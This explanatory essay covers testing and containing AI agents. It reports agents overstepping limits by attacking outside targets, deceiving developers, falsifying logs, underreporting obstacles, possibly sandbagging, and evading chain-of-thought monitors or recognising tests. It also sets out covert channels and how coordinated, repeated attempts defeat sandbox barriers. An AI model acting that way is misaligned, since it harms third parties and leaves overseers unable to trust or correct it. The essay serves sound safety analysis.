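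The tests must also resemble real use. A tester whose trial classes all have free places will never see the agent remove someone from a waiting list, however many times they run it. OpenAI's agents in July were most likely to discuss a task on the message board when the task was impossible, so testing them only on solvable tasks would have made this behaviour look much rarer. Developers can collect realistic requests from earlier customers, but people use a more capable agent for new purposes, and the websites it visits change.

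The agent also changes. An aircraft's software may stay the same for years, but OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with a new version about eleven weeks after it began releasing Astra. Strictly, each new version starts with no clean runs. Testers usually assume that a new model will behave much like the previous one. This assumption is often reasonable, but the earlier runs do not show that it is true.

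### Models that recognise a test

Another assumption is that the agent behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. Ordinary software can violate this assumption, as when Volkswagen's engineers programmed its diesel cars to produce lower emissions during official tests. A language model can behave differently during tests without anyone programming it to. Its training data includes a great deal about tests, so it can develop evaluation awareness, the recognition that it is being tested, from clues such as an invented company name or a task that is a little too neat.

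In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They had trained two models to follow written rules against covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that a user would want. The rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But the models' written reasoning often showed that they recognised the tests, and the researchers found evidence that recognising a test made covert action less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the models believe that nobody is testing them.

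The effect on the rule of three can be severe. Suppose an agent misbehaves only when it takes a situation to be real, and it recognises a share *a* of the tests. Only the remaining runs reveal anything, so the limit becomes

*p* ≈ 3/((1 − *a*)*n*).

If the agent recognises 90% of 3,000 tests, only 300 runs are useful, and the upper limit on its failure rate is 1% instead of 0.1%. If it recognises all of them, no number of runs is enough. The tester also doesn't know what share the agent recognises, because it can recognise a test without writing that down.

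Newer models have made the problem of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, harder to dismiss. According to the newsletter Transformer, Apollo found higher rates of it in GPT-6 Astra and concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed still more signs of evaluation awareness. The AI commentator Zvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, citing OpenAI's system card (its report on testing the model), that the model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. Reading the chain of thought is one of the main ways to find out whether a model has recognised a test, so a clean transcript is now weaker evidence than it was in 2025.

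The same doubt applies to tests of what a model can do. A model might sandbag, or perform badly on purpose. Transformer reports that OpenAI wrote of GPT-6 Astra that if it tried to do this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Zvi suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra held back in some tests of its biological knowledge, partly because different evaluators reached different conclusions about how much it had improved. But evaluators could also disagree without any sandbagging if they tested different skills.

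Even an honest score shows only the minimum a model can do. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest in under five and a half hours, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had not planted a route for the model to find. It thinks the model can probably do more than the test revealed. AISI's failed forecast also shows that experienced testers can misjudge how long a test will remain difficult.

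Evaluation awareness can also make a model behave worse. In one of Anthropic's July incidents, Mythos 5 published a malicious package after convincing itself that the internet it was using was not real. A model that believes it is in a simulation may do things that it would refuse to do to real people. Testers who know that a model recognised a test therefore cannot assume that it would fail more often in real use.

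### Forecasting failures from near misses

Testers who record only whether each reply was good or bad discard useful information. Two requests may both produce a harmless reply, although one would produce a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts and the other once in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used such differences to forecast failures that had not occurred in the tests. Their method has five steps:

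1. Collect a sample of perhaps 1,000 queries of the same kind that people will send after release.
2. For each query, measure its elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's reply shows a particular unwanted behaviour. A tester can send the query hundreds of times and count. It is cheaper to look up the probability that the model assigns to one specific bad reply.
3. Keep the ten queries with the highest elicitation probabilities.
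4. Convert each probability *p* to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), and plot it against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Fit a straight line through the points.
5. Extend the line to the scale of the release. For 100,000 queries, read off the score that only one query in 100,000 should exceed, and convert it back to a probability.

If *S*(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, the line is log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*, where *a* and *b* are estimated from the ten measured points. The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as record floods. For many kinds of data, the largest values follow one of three standard patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution.

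An invented example shows what the line implies. For simplicity, it uses two measured points instead of ten.

| Query | Chance of a bad reply | How the tester knows |
|---|---|---|
| Worst in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| Worst in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| Worst in 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| Worst in 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The measured chances are 10^−6 and 10^−4, so the exponent shrinks by a third when the number of queries grows tenfold. Extending this pattern gives forecasts of about 10^−2.67 and 10^−1.78. A tester who sent each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no bad reply, but would still have reason to expect one at 100,000 queries.

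Small risks also add up over many queries. If each of a million queries has a one in a million chance of a bad reply, the chance of at least one bad reply is 1 − (1 − 10^−6)^1,000,000, or about 63%. Jones and colleagues found that this combined risk could be high even when no single query was likely to cause a failure.

Jones and colleagues checked the method on cases where they could measure the right answer. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, a language model wrote 100,000 queries seeking instructions for making it. They then used small samples to forecast the worst query in much larger sets. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, they reported 72%. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten), so some misses must have been very large.

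The straight-line method still did better than a simpler one that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The simpler method's estimates were off by an average of 2.4 powers of ten, and it underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method. Underestimates matter because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

In an experiment closer to the behaviour of agents, Jones and colleagues gave a model 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant. They then asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were wrong by an average of 5 percentage points. In the more useful cases, where no instructions in the sample had made the misaligned answer more likely than the alternative, the average error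 was 14 points. The researchers acknowledge that choosing between two written options is very different from acting over many steps.

The forecasts are most likely to fail when the sample is small, the release is far larger than the sample, or the kinds of query change after release. The line is fitted to ten points, so another sample can give a different line, and a small sample may not reach the part of the tail where the points lie straight. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for releases up to 1,000 times larger than the sample, but real services handle billions of queries. They also assumed that people would send the same kinds of query after release as before. That assumption fails if an attacker changes tactics after each refusal or a customer finds a new use for the model.

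Step 2 is quick for a short reply, but OpenAI's agents in July worked for days, and repeating such a run hundreds of times for each task would be very expensive. The cheaper version of the step doesn't work here, because an agent could carry out an attack in countless ways, and no single piece of text corresponds to all of them. The line may also be a poor guide to behaviour outside tests if the model recognises when it is being tested.

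The method's most basic limit is that it can forecast rare behaviour only if a tester has already thought of it. A tester could have measured how often agents leave messages for one another, but would have had little reason to measure anything like the attack on Hugging Face.

Testers can also search for failures directly, by adjusting prompts or retraining the model until the unwanted behaviour appears. Jones and colleagues note that testers may find failures too rare to matter and miss others by searching in the wrong place. They suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities on real queries after release, since a rise in the highest of them could give warning before the first failure.

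### Can a capable planner be tested at all?

Some researchers think that testing will eventually fail altogether for "long-term planning agents", which choose whichever plan they expect to serve a goal best over a long period. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, an article in *Science*, that such an agent has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, because people might otherwise interfere with its plan. Bengio and Russell, two of the article's five authors, also contributed to the proposal for guaranteed safe AI.

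It is hard to test whether a capable agent would try to escape in a way that is both safe and informative. The agent may take a real opportunity to escape, but it can recognise a fake one and behave well until a better one comes along.

A test is uninformative if dangerous agents are as likely to pass it as safe ones. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent is dangerous, and safe agents always pass the test. If a dangerous agent would pass only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the tester's estimate to about 2%. If a dangerous agent would also always pass, the estimate stays at 10% however many times the tester repeats the test.

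Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. They argue that the controls have to apply before such a system exists because testing it afterwards would not show whether it was dangerous.

One reply is that current agents are not good enough at telling what is real. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face because of a scorer that did not exist, and Mythos 5 mistook unconnected developers for legitimate targets. These agents also broke rules in tests, where people could find the evidence, instead of waiting for a better opportunity. This is a good reason to think that tests are still informative, but it becomes weaker as agents get better at recognising when they are being tested.

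Testers could also give an agent a small but real opportunity to misbehave, such as access to a real account that holds only £50. An agent that leaves the money because it hopes for a larger sum later risks being replaced before it gets the chance, since developers now replace models every few months. But an agent might also leave the money because it expects later versions to share its goal, in which case it would lose little by waiting.

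Developers can also look for dangerous tendencies in weaker models that cannot yet hide them. This works only if the tendencies develop before the ability to conceal them and then carry over from one version to the next. Whether they do is an empirical question, and probably the one that matters most to the disagreement. It is also uncertain whether today's agents are long-term planners in the relevant sense. Training rewards them for completing tasks, which does not establish that they pursue any goal beyond the task.

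The argument applies only when an agent passes a test. If the agent misbehaves, testers have learned something important whatever the agent believed, although they may still have to work out how it would behave elsewhere. Two such failures in 2026 gave people useful warnings.

### What tests caught in 2026

After its agents targeted real people in July, AISI tested for similar behaviour in a simulation. It tested GPT-6 Astra before the public release, with OpenAI's filters against cyber attacks switched off. It looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker corrupts software that other people rely on. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack on targets outside its scope in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none.

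The model invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. AISI then tightened the instructions, limiting the agent to a list of local systems. Even so, GPT-6 Astra sometimes completed an attack on a simulated target on the internet. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automatic.

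GPT-6 Astra looks more dangerous than GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's tests but much safer in OpenAI's own. In one OpenAI test, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to the security company Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI also reported that Astra was significantly less likely than its predecessor to take destructive actions in realistic browsing and office tasks.

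Both sets of results could be accurate, because the tests presented different temptations. Astra might also have recognised OpenAI's test more easily, or its training might have discouraged the shortcut it offered. Someone who had seen only the 0% result would have badly misjudged how the model would behave in AISI's simulation. The rule of three cannot correct for this, because it covers only further runs of the same test.

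AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results, because the model may have noticed signs that its surroundings were artificial. Moving from the live internet to a simulation removed the danger to real people but left AISI less certain what the behaviour meant. This is a mild version of the dilemma that Cohen and colleagues describe. AISI still thinks the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation, though OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block it.

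The simulation successfully forecast a known kind of behaviour. Mythos 5 had deceived developers in July, and AISI found that a new model from a different company would do something similar. Help Net Security quotes the institute as saying that information from earlier incidents is valuable for such forecasts, but that spotting failures no previous model has shown "remains an urgent and open technical question".

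Testing also led OpenAI to abandon the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company confirmed the decision on 28 September 2026. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was less reliable than its predecessor at explaining what it had done. It could also carry on without asking permission and use outside tools when that might be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which cites a Wall Street Journal report.

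The same model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was better at finishing difficult tasks, so a test that measured only completed tasks would have shown an improvement. OpenAI had been trying to reduce "model laziness", in which a model stops before the work is complete, and Jain said it was hard to balance persistence against staying in scope. For example, a booking agent needs some persistence to be useful when a class is full, but too much may lead it to look at other people's bookings.

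OpenAI could detect the problem because it already had tests for deception and scope, and a previous model to compare the new one with. The new model did worse on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not name, according to Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*. Without knowing the tests or the size of the difference, outsiders cannot judge how close the decision was or whether another company would have made it.

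Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*). It performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, though it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI may have repaired much of what went wrong in GPT-6.1. But Zvi argues that similar scores mean developers are losing ground, because he expects such tests to become more misleading over time. GPT-6.2 Astra is more aware of being tested, which makes his argument hard to rule out, and rerunning the same tests would not settle the question.

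## Why is the problem compared to containing a determined adversary?

Counting clean runs works well for failures that happen by chance but less well for agents, because an agent that meets an obstacle may look for a way round it and find a weakness that ordinary use would never have revealed. Security engineers have dealt with this kind of failure for decades, although until recently people did the searching. They plan for a determined adversary, an opponent who searches for a weakness, adapts to defences and keeps trying. After the incidents of summer 2026, several security engineers described AI agents in similar terms.

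### Accidents and attacks

One of Britain's largest banks once wanted its cash machines to keep paying out overnight, while its main computers were busy. It stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip, so a machine could check the PIN without contacting the bank. But nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A man with a card-encoding machine changed the account number on his own card to someone else's, entered his own PIN and took the other person's money. He taught other criminals the trick, and the bank eventually had to check every withdrawal online.

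The thief could change the account number on the card's strip whenever he liked. In principle, a scratch could have done the same, but it would have had to turn one valid number into another and leave the rest of the strip readable, which might not have happened for centuries.

The case comes from *Programming Satan’s Computer*, a 1995 paper by the Cambridge computer scientists Anderson and Needham. It compares designing secure systems to programming a computer that gives answers which are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Most engineers work on Murphy's computer, where things go wrong by themselves. In *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, Schneier (2001) distinguished more explicitly between reliable software, which has to survive random errors, and secure software, which has to survive someone trying to make it "fail in the worst possible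 way at the worst possible time".

Such flaws can go unnoticed for years even in very small systems. In 1978 Needham helped to design a way for two people to confirm each other's identity over a network by exchanging a few short messages. Seventeen years later, another researcher noticed that a third person could relay messages between them and impersonate one of them. The mathematician John Conway had pointed out that the same trick works in postal chess, where a beginner can play two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. Normal use would not have exposed the flaw, because nothing goes wrong unless somebody deliberately relays the messages in this way.

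Attacks also make evidence less reliable, because an intruder may have falsified the logs. An air-crash investigator doesn't have to consider whether the broken part altered the flight recorder's data. The people who investigated OpenAI's agents couldn't assume that the logs were genuine, because some of the agents had falsified records of their own actions.

### Keeping a program in

Unlike the bank, which was trying to keep criminals out, a developer who puts an agent in a sandbox is trying to keep a program in. Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox, named this task in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He imagined a customer who gives private data to a program that someone else wrote. The customer wants the program to do its work without passing the data to its author.

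The program could leak the data in an obvious way, such as saving it to a file that its author can open. Less obviously, it could hide information in the amount of the bill for the service, which the author has to see, or make the computer run faster or slower in a pattern that another program can measure. Lampson called this last kind of path a covert channel because nobody intended it to carry information. Unlike a wrong answer, which at least gives the customer evidence of the error, a leak generally leaves no sign.

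Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Total isolation would solve the problem, but he considered it impractical. He proposed instead that if a confined program calls a second program, the second program must be confined too, unless the customer trusts it not to leak data or help others leak it.

OpenAI's sandbox failed this test in July because the package service the agents shared passed on what they wrote. Fixing that service would not have closed every channel. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that researchers later found another of the agents' message boards, dating from May and holding roughly 18,000 messages, on an obscure German wiki. Someone listing possible channels in advance would probably not have included that page.

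However, the confinement problem is only part of what developers face with agents. Lampson was concerned with leaks of information, but an agent can also cancel a stranger's booking without revealing anything private. Lampson's untrustworthy program also had an author who had planned the leak and was waiting for the data. Nobody planned the message boards, so the comparison needs another explanation for why agents would look for a way out at all.

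### Searching without malice

Security engineers are used to looking at systems as an attacker would. Schneier (2008), in *The Security Mindset*, recalls opening a toy ant farm with a friend and finding a card to post to the company, which would then send the ants. His friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to any address written on the card.

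Yudkowsky applied this way of thinking to AI in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In it, a security professional describes a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10^2,400 possible inputs. If 10^100 of them make the program misbehave, a random input has only a 1 in 10^2,300 chance of causing trouble. At a billion random inputs a second, the program would almost certainly run until the end of the universe without a fault, but someone who understands it might find a bad input in an afternoon.

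The other character concludes that the danger lies in facing a clever opponent. The professional says this is almost right, but "what matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part". In other words, rare faults become likely when something selects for them, even without hatred or an opponent.

An agent can do this kind of selecting while carrying out an ordinary task:

1. It tries the direct route to its goal.
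2. A barrier stops it, often with an error message that gives some indication of why.
3. It uses this information to think of other routes and tries them.
4. It continues with whichever route seems to bring it closer to the goal.

An agent that meets a barrier may look for another way through, like a burglar who finds the front door locked. It may not distinguish a deliberate barrier from an accidental one, such as a broken link. Training can encourage this. Olivia Buzek, an engineer at IBM, says in IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem* that developers often train agents to complete a task by any available route.

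An agent may try to get past security protections even when its goal is harmless. Thorbecke's *Rogue Chinese AI really wants to go to the zoo* describes agents trying to find out which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most visitors use. They tried to get round a map service's protections against automated access, and probed protected systems in the process. The researchers who discovered the agents found no evidence that they had reached any private data. Tencent, the Chinese technology company whose cloud platform the agents ran on, said the activity came from tests of other companies' models.

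A barrier can therefore prompt an agent to look for ways around it. If a gym class has free places, a booking agent has no reason to try anything unusual, and the gym's software may look secure. The agent starts looking for other ways to get a place only when the class is full.

### Why many attempts defeat good barriers

Suppose a developer puts two barriers between an agent and the internet. Each stops 99% of the inputs that reach it, and the two are independent, so only 1% of 1%, or one random input in 10,000, gets through both. That sounds safe. But if each attempt gets through with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is

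1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Number of varied attempts | If 1 in 10,000 gets through | If 1 in 1,000 gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1% | 10% |
| 1,200 | 11% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 63% | Over 99.99% |

Making many attempts helps only if the attempts vary, because the same request made 10,000 times against the same barrier will probably fail every time. About 1,200 agents used the message board in July. Real agents make many attempts, but even if each had made only one, with an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would have been about 70%.

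The formula also treats each attempt as a fresh guess, but an agent can learn from its failures. A four-digit combination lock has 10,000 settings, and a thief may have to try all of them. If each wheel clicks at the right digit, the thief can solve one wheel at a time and needs at most 40 tries. Informative error messages can help an agent in the same way. An agent that can tell when it has passed the first of the two barriers needs an average of 100 attempts for each, or 200 in total, compared with 10,000 for an agent that has to pass both at once by luck.

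Agents that share what they learn do better still. Suppose ten agents face these two barriers and each can make 20 attempts. An agent working alone has about a 1.7% chance of passing both, so the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is about 16%. If they post their discoveries on a message board, once one agent gets past the first barrier the others can go straight to the second. Together they have 200 attempts to get two successes, which raises the chance to about 60% with the same agents and the same barriers.

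Copies of a model tend to have the same ideas, which offers some protection when they can't communicate. If 1,200 agents made only 100 different attempts, as they might, the 70% chance in the table would fall to 10%. A message board weakens this protection too, because agents can see what others have tried and divide up the rest. OpenAI's agents did this in July, when they reserved equipment and assigned one another projects.

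Adding more barriers may help less than the arithmetic implies. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, a programmer encrypts a password file and hides the key elsewhere on the same computer. Hiding seven keys would not be much safer, because an intruder who has found two of them has probably found a way to read the whole disk. Two barriers in a sandbox may similarly depend on the same operating system. If one attempt in 1,000 exploits a flaw that defeats both, the right-hand column of the table applies, however good each barrier is by itself.

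### Cotra's "losing battle"

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, told Sabin (2026, *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*) that concentrating only on securing test environments is a "losing battle". She expects agents to be much more capable in six months, and says that if they have the same motives as the agents in July, they will "try their hardest to find holes in your security". She concludes that developers have to remove models' motivation to cheat on tests. She also wants common rules enforced on every company.

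A developer could improve a sandbox and still face a higher chance of a breach. Using the figures above, suppose the developer fixes enough flaws to halve the chance of success per attempt, from 0.1% to 0.05%. If the next generation of agents makes three times as many attempts, 3,600 instead of 1,200, the chance of a breach rises from 70% to about 83%. More capable agents should also choose better attempts, which would raise the chance further.

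Recent experience supports the premise about capability. OpenAI's agents set up a new message board within about a day after the company restarted its tests, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company launched in November, broke into a simulated network that AISI had expected to withstand every model released in 2026. But the argument also assumes that agents will always be able to find another flaw. A repaired flaw normally stays repaired, and developers have the source code, decide what the sandbox contains, and can use their own agents to look for flaws before a test begins. If they remove flaws faster than new software adds them, better agents might make sandboxes more secure. Which side gains more is an empirical question that two or three incidents don't settle.

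The premise about motives is less certain, because developers retrain their models. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, went outside its scope more often than its predecessor in AISI's simulation of supply-chain attacks, but less often in one of OpenAI's own tests. Cotra's claim is conditional, however, and she does not say that developers should stop improving their sandboxes. It is hard to disagree with the limited version of her argument, that a developer whose training keeps giving agents a motive to escape should not rely on sandboxes alone.

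Yudkowsky had reached a similar conclusion nine years earlier. He wrote that AI systems "should never be running a search that will hurt you" if it finds something. He thought it better to design a system that never starts such a search than to rely on blocking every route and hope the search fails. His sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, adds that someone building an ordinary internet service can look up how others have protected theirs, but the builders of a very new kind of system may have to invent their own best practices.

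### Octopuses, genies and insiders

Other specialists use different comparisons, which affect their recommendations less than one might expect. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, called AI models "the cleverest octopus escape artists" in CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly*. She puts much of her hope in alignment, so that models try to do their tasks without being destructive, even though her comparison suggests a need for stronger containment. She also thinks anyone who runs agents should be prepared for them to do unexpected things.

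In the same report, Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, worries that models will behave increasingly like computer viruses, and wants developers to strengthen safeguards now. Schneier prefers to compare an agent to a genie, which is not an opponent but grants a wish in a way the person did not want. He concludes that people should watch for such behaviour and be ready to undo it. That is good advice when the action can be undone, but Bird's agent told him that it could not undo the cancellation.

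All three comparisons leave out the access that people willingly give agents. An octopus has to escape its tank and a virus has to break into a computer, but a user may give an agent passwords, files and a bank card on the first day. Schuett (2026), in *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, therefore compares agents to insiders, such as employees, who can do damage with legitimate credentials. He concludes that traditional security controls are not enough.

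Anthropic had already used this comparison in 2025, after testing 16 models from several developers in invented office scenarios. It reported that some models had "resorted to malicious insider behaviours", including blackmail, to reach a goal or avoid being replaced. The company thought those exact scenarios were unlikely to occur in reality, according to ITWeb's *AI breaks through to the other side*.

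For everyday use, the insider is probably the best of these comparisons. Bird had given his agent permission to act for him, and the gym's software accepted its requests. For a test in a sandbox, the escape artist fits better. Molige (2026) notes in *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* that agents in the recent incidents looked for other routes when something blocked them, as human attackers do. But any comparison to people needs some caution, because an agent optimising for a goal does not have to think like a human attacker.

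Defenders often decide what to protect by asking what a criminal would gain from attacking it. Hardly anyone would put serious effort into breaking a Pilates waiting list, but an agent might, because its effort costs the user very little and the list stands between it and its goal. OpenAI's agents spent days on a scorer that did not exist. A thief would probably have wanted better evidence that it existed before spending that long on it.

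### Where the comparison fails

An adversary wants the defender to lose, while an agent that is only trying to finish a task will cause damage only when it helps or when the agent fails to notice it. Assuming the worst fault at the worst time is therefore inaccurate for most agents, but it is cautious. A barrier that can stop an adversary should also stop an agent that has the same abilities and access but no wish to do harm. The drawback is that a developer who defends against the worst case will block many harmless actions.

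Developers also know far more about an agent than anyone knows about an enemy. In July the investigators could read the agents' written reasoning, and OpenAI could then run the same models again with different instructions to see how often they attacked outside systems. An army can't rerun a battle to see how the enemy would act under different orders. Above all, a developer can retrain the agent or decide not to use it.

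These advantages are smaller in practice than they sound. The investigators left most of the reading to AI, and Ryan Greenblatt semi-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation", Sabin reports. Retraining can also make the problem worse, since OpenAI's training had rewarded some of the behaviour that led to the attack. A model that recognises a test may also behave differently when its developer runs it again.

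Copies of an agent don't all behave alike, either. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the other 500 may have been busy or already finished rather than unwilling, but at least one declined, and another agent vetoed a plan to deceive someone. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model stopped of its own accord once it recognised that its target was real, which a determined adversary would not have done.

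This variety is encouraging for anyone who hopes to train better agents, but it offers less protection than it seems to. If each of 1,200 agents has a 99.9% chance of holding back, there is about a 70% chance that at least one will not hold back. One agent found the credentials that made it possible to get into Hugging Face, and hundreds of others followed.

### Does it excuse the developers?

Some critics think that comparing an agent to an adversary is misleading because it attributes motives to software and may let the people who built it avoid blame. Bernard Montel, a senior technologist at the security company Tenable, makes this objection in TechRadar's *Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame* (2026). He describes models as mathematical optimisation engines without malice or free will. He argues that the word "rogue" makes a software failure look like an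 unpredictable rebellion, and that companies then debate science fiction instead of restricting what their agents can reach, while regulators overlook legal liability.

Thorbecke, a columnist for Bloomberg Opinion, agrees that describing AI in human terms feeds hype and shifts responsibility away from the people who build and deploy it. But she adds that technical jargon can make serious incidents hard to understand. Thickstun also told Anadolu that people should not treat every such incident as "rogue AI", and he regards them as an alignment problem. He worries more about hype than about excuses, and suspects that OpenAI could benefit from regulation that puts the largest AI companies at the centre of oversight.

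The critics have a good case about the summer's incidents. OpenAI restarted its tests after its staff saw agents misuse the package service, and Anthropic and its contractor did not check whether their test machines were online. Developers had also deliberately reduced the models' normal safeguards. Jacqui Muller, a researcher at Belgium Campus iTversity in South Africa, told ITWeb that removing safeguards for a test "does not remove the responsibility to contain the test".

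But in computer security, having an adversary has never been much of an excuse for weak security. Anderson and Needham cite surveys of banking systems and utility meters which found that most real security failures came from people exploiting blunders in design and management. The bank should have tied each PIN to an account because thieves exist. If developers have grounds to expect that an agent will search for weaknesses, they are more responsible for the weaknesses they leave.

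A threat model also doesn't need to include a motive. It states what a system is defended against and what the opponent is assumed able to do. The Indian Express' *After incidents involving AI agents* notes that until recently the opponent was a human with intent, and that agents complicate this. That is less of a problem if the threat model lists only abilities, such as being able to read error messages, write programs and try 10,000 routes. Rowan Howard-Jones, one of the researchers who found the zoo agents, also avoids the question of motive. Thorbecke reports her rough definition of rogue behaviour as acting outside the bounds of a task. For example, if a user asks an agent for a bank balance but forgets to provide the login details, the agent should not hack into the bank.

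Montel's advice depends on the same assumption. He says companies "should never assume a model will follow instructions" to stay away from outside networks or sensitive files, and that the network itself must enforce the limit. A security engineer would plan for an adversary the same way. Montel rejects the language of escape yet recommends containment, whereas Moussouris compares models to escaping octopuses but hopes for better alignment. Montel's employer sells security products, which may make containment more attractive to him, but this doesn't make his advice wrong.

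A threat model that lists only abilities, however, gives developers no reason to try fixes that depend on an agent's motives. Cotra's argument relies on motives, because it predicts that future agents will keep looking for holes if they want what the agents wanted in July. "Want" here can mean that training has produced a stable tendency that will show up in new situations, without implying that an agent has feelings or resents its sandbox. Developers can test for such a tendency. If the agents attacked Hugging Face to find solutions, removing the solutions should make a similar attack less likely. If they wanted to learn about the scorer, it might help more to tell them truthfully how the scoring works.

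## What limits hold without predicting what the agent will do?

Limits on what an agent can access work even if nobody knows the agent's goals, unlike fixes aimed at its motives. A booking agent with no payment details can't spend its user's money, whether it tries to upgrade a ticket, misreads a price or follows a stranger's instructions. Nobody has to predict its plan, because any plan that involves paying fails at the payment step. A program with no network route to a company's servers can't attack them, and one with a budget of £50 can't spend more.

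Withholding a credential (a password or digital key that a system accepts as proof of permission) is a firm limit only if the agent can't get one elsewhere. OpenAI's agents started their test in July without any credentials for Hugging Face, then found some that users had left on the internet. Developers therefore usually have to limit an agent's network access too.

### Refusing by default

Security engineers had principles for setting such limits long before AI agents existed. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight. One of them, fail-safe defaults, is the rule of default deny, which forbids everything that nobody has expressly permitted.

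Their argument is about what happens when the person who sets the rules makes a mistake. Suppose a developer lists the websites a booking agent may visit and forgets the gym's payment page. The agent gets stuck, the user complains and the developer adds the page. If the developer instead lists the forbidden sites and forgets one, everything seems to work, and the developer may not notice the mistake until the agent does something harmful there.

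Another of the eight principles is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended it mainly to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so the case for it doesn't depend on the program being hostile.

Least privilege does require predicting what access the job will need. That is easy for a program that always does the same thing. But a language model can do so many different things that *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes it as representing all possible programs at once. If a user asks an agent to "sort out my week", nobody can say beforehand which files and accounts the agent will need. Predicting access is still easier than predicting how the agent might misbehave, and a mistake does less harm, because an agent with too little access stops or asks for more.

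Some researchers want to grant access for one task at a time. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats every tool an agent can see as authority it already holds, and argues that riskier tools should become available only when the task needs them and someone has authorised their use. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), decisions about access must be made outside the agent. But if a second AI model makes them, it can also misjudge what the task needs.

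The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) calls this approach "adaptive least privilege" and lists it among the open research questions. One difficulty is that people want agents for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from an inbox every day, and an agent that loses its access after each task has to regain it before the next run.

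### How likely and how bad

In May 2026 Anthropic described how it limits its own agents. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do, which is the blast radius. Multiplying the two gives the expected damage:

expected damage = chance of failure × damage if it fails.

Anthropic says that training and safeguards have steadily reduced the chance of failure, but that the damage a failure could do grows as models become more capable and receive more access. The company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

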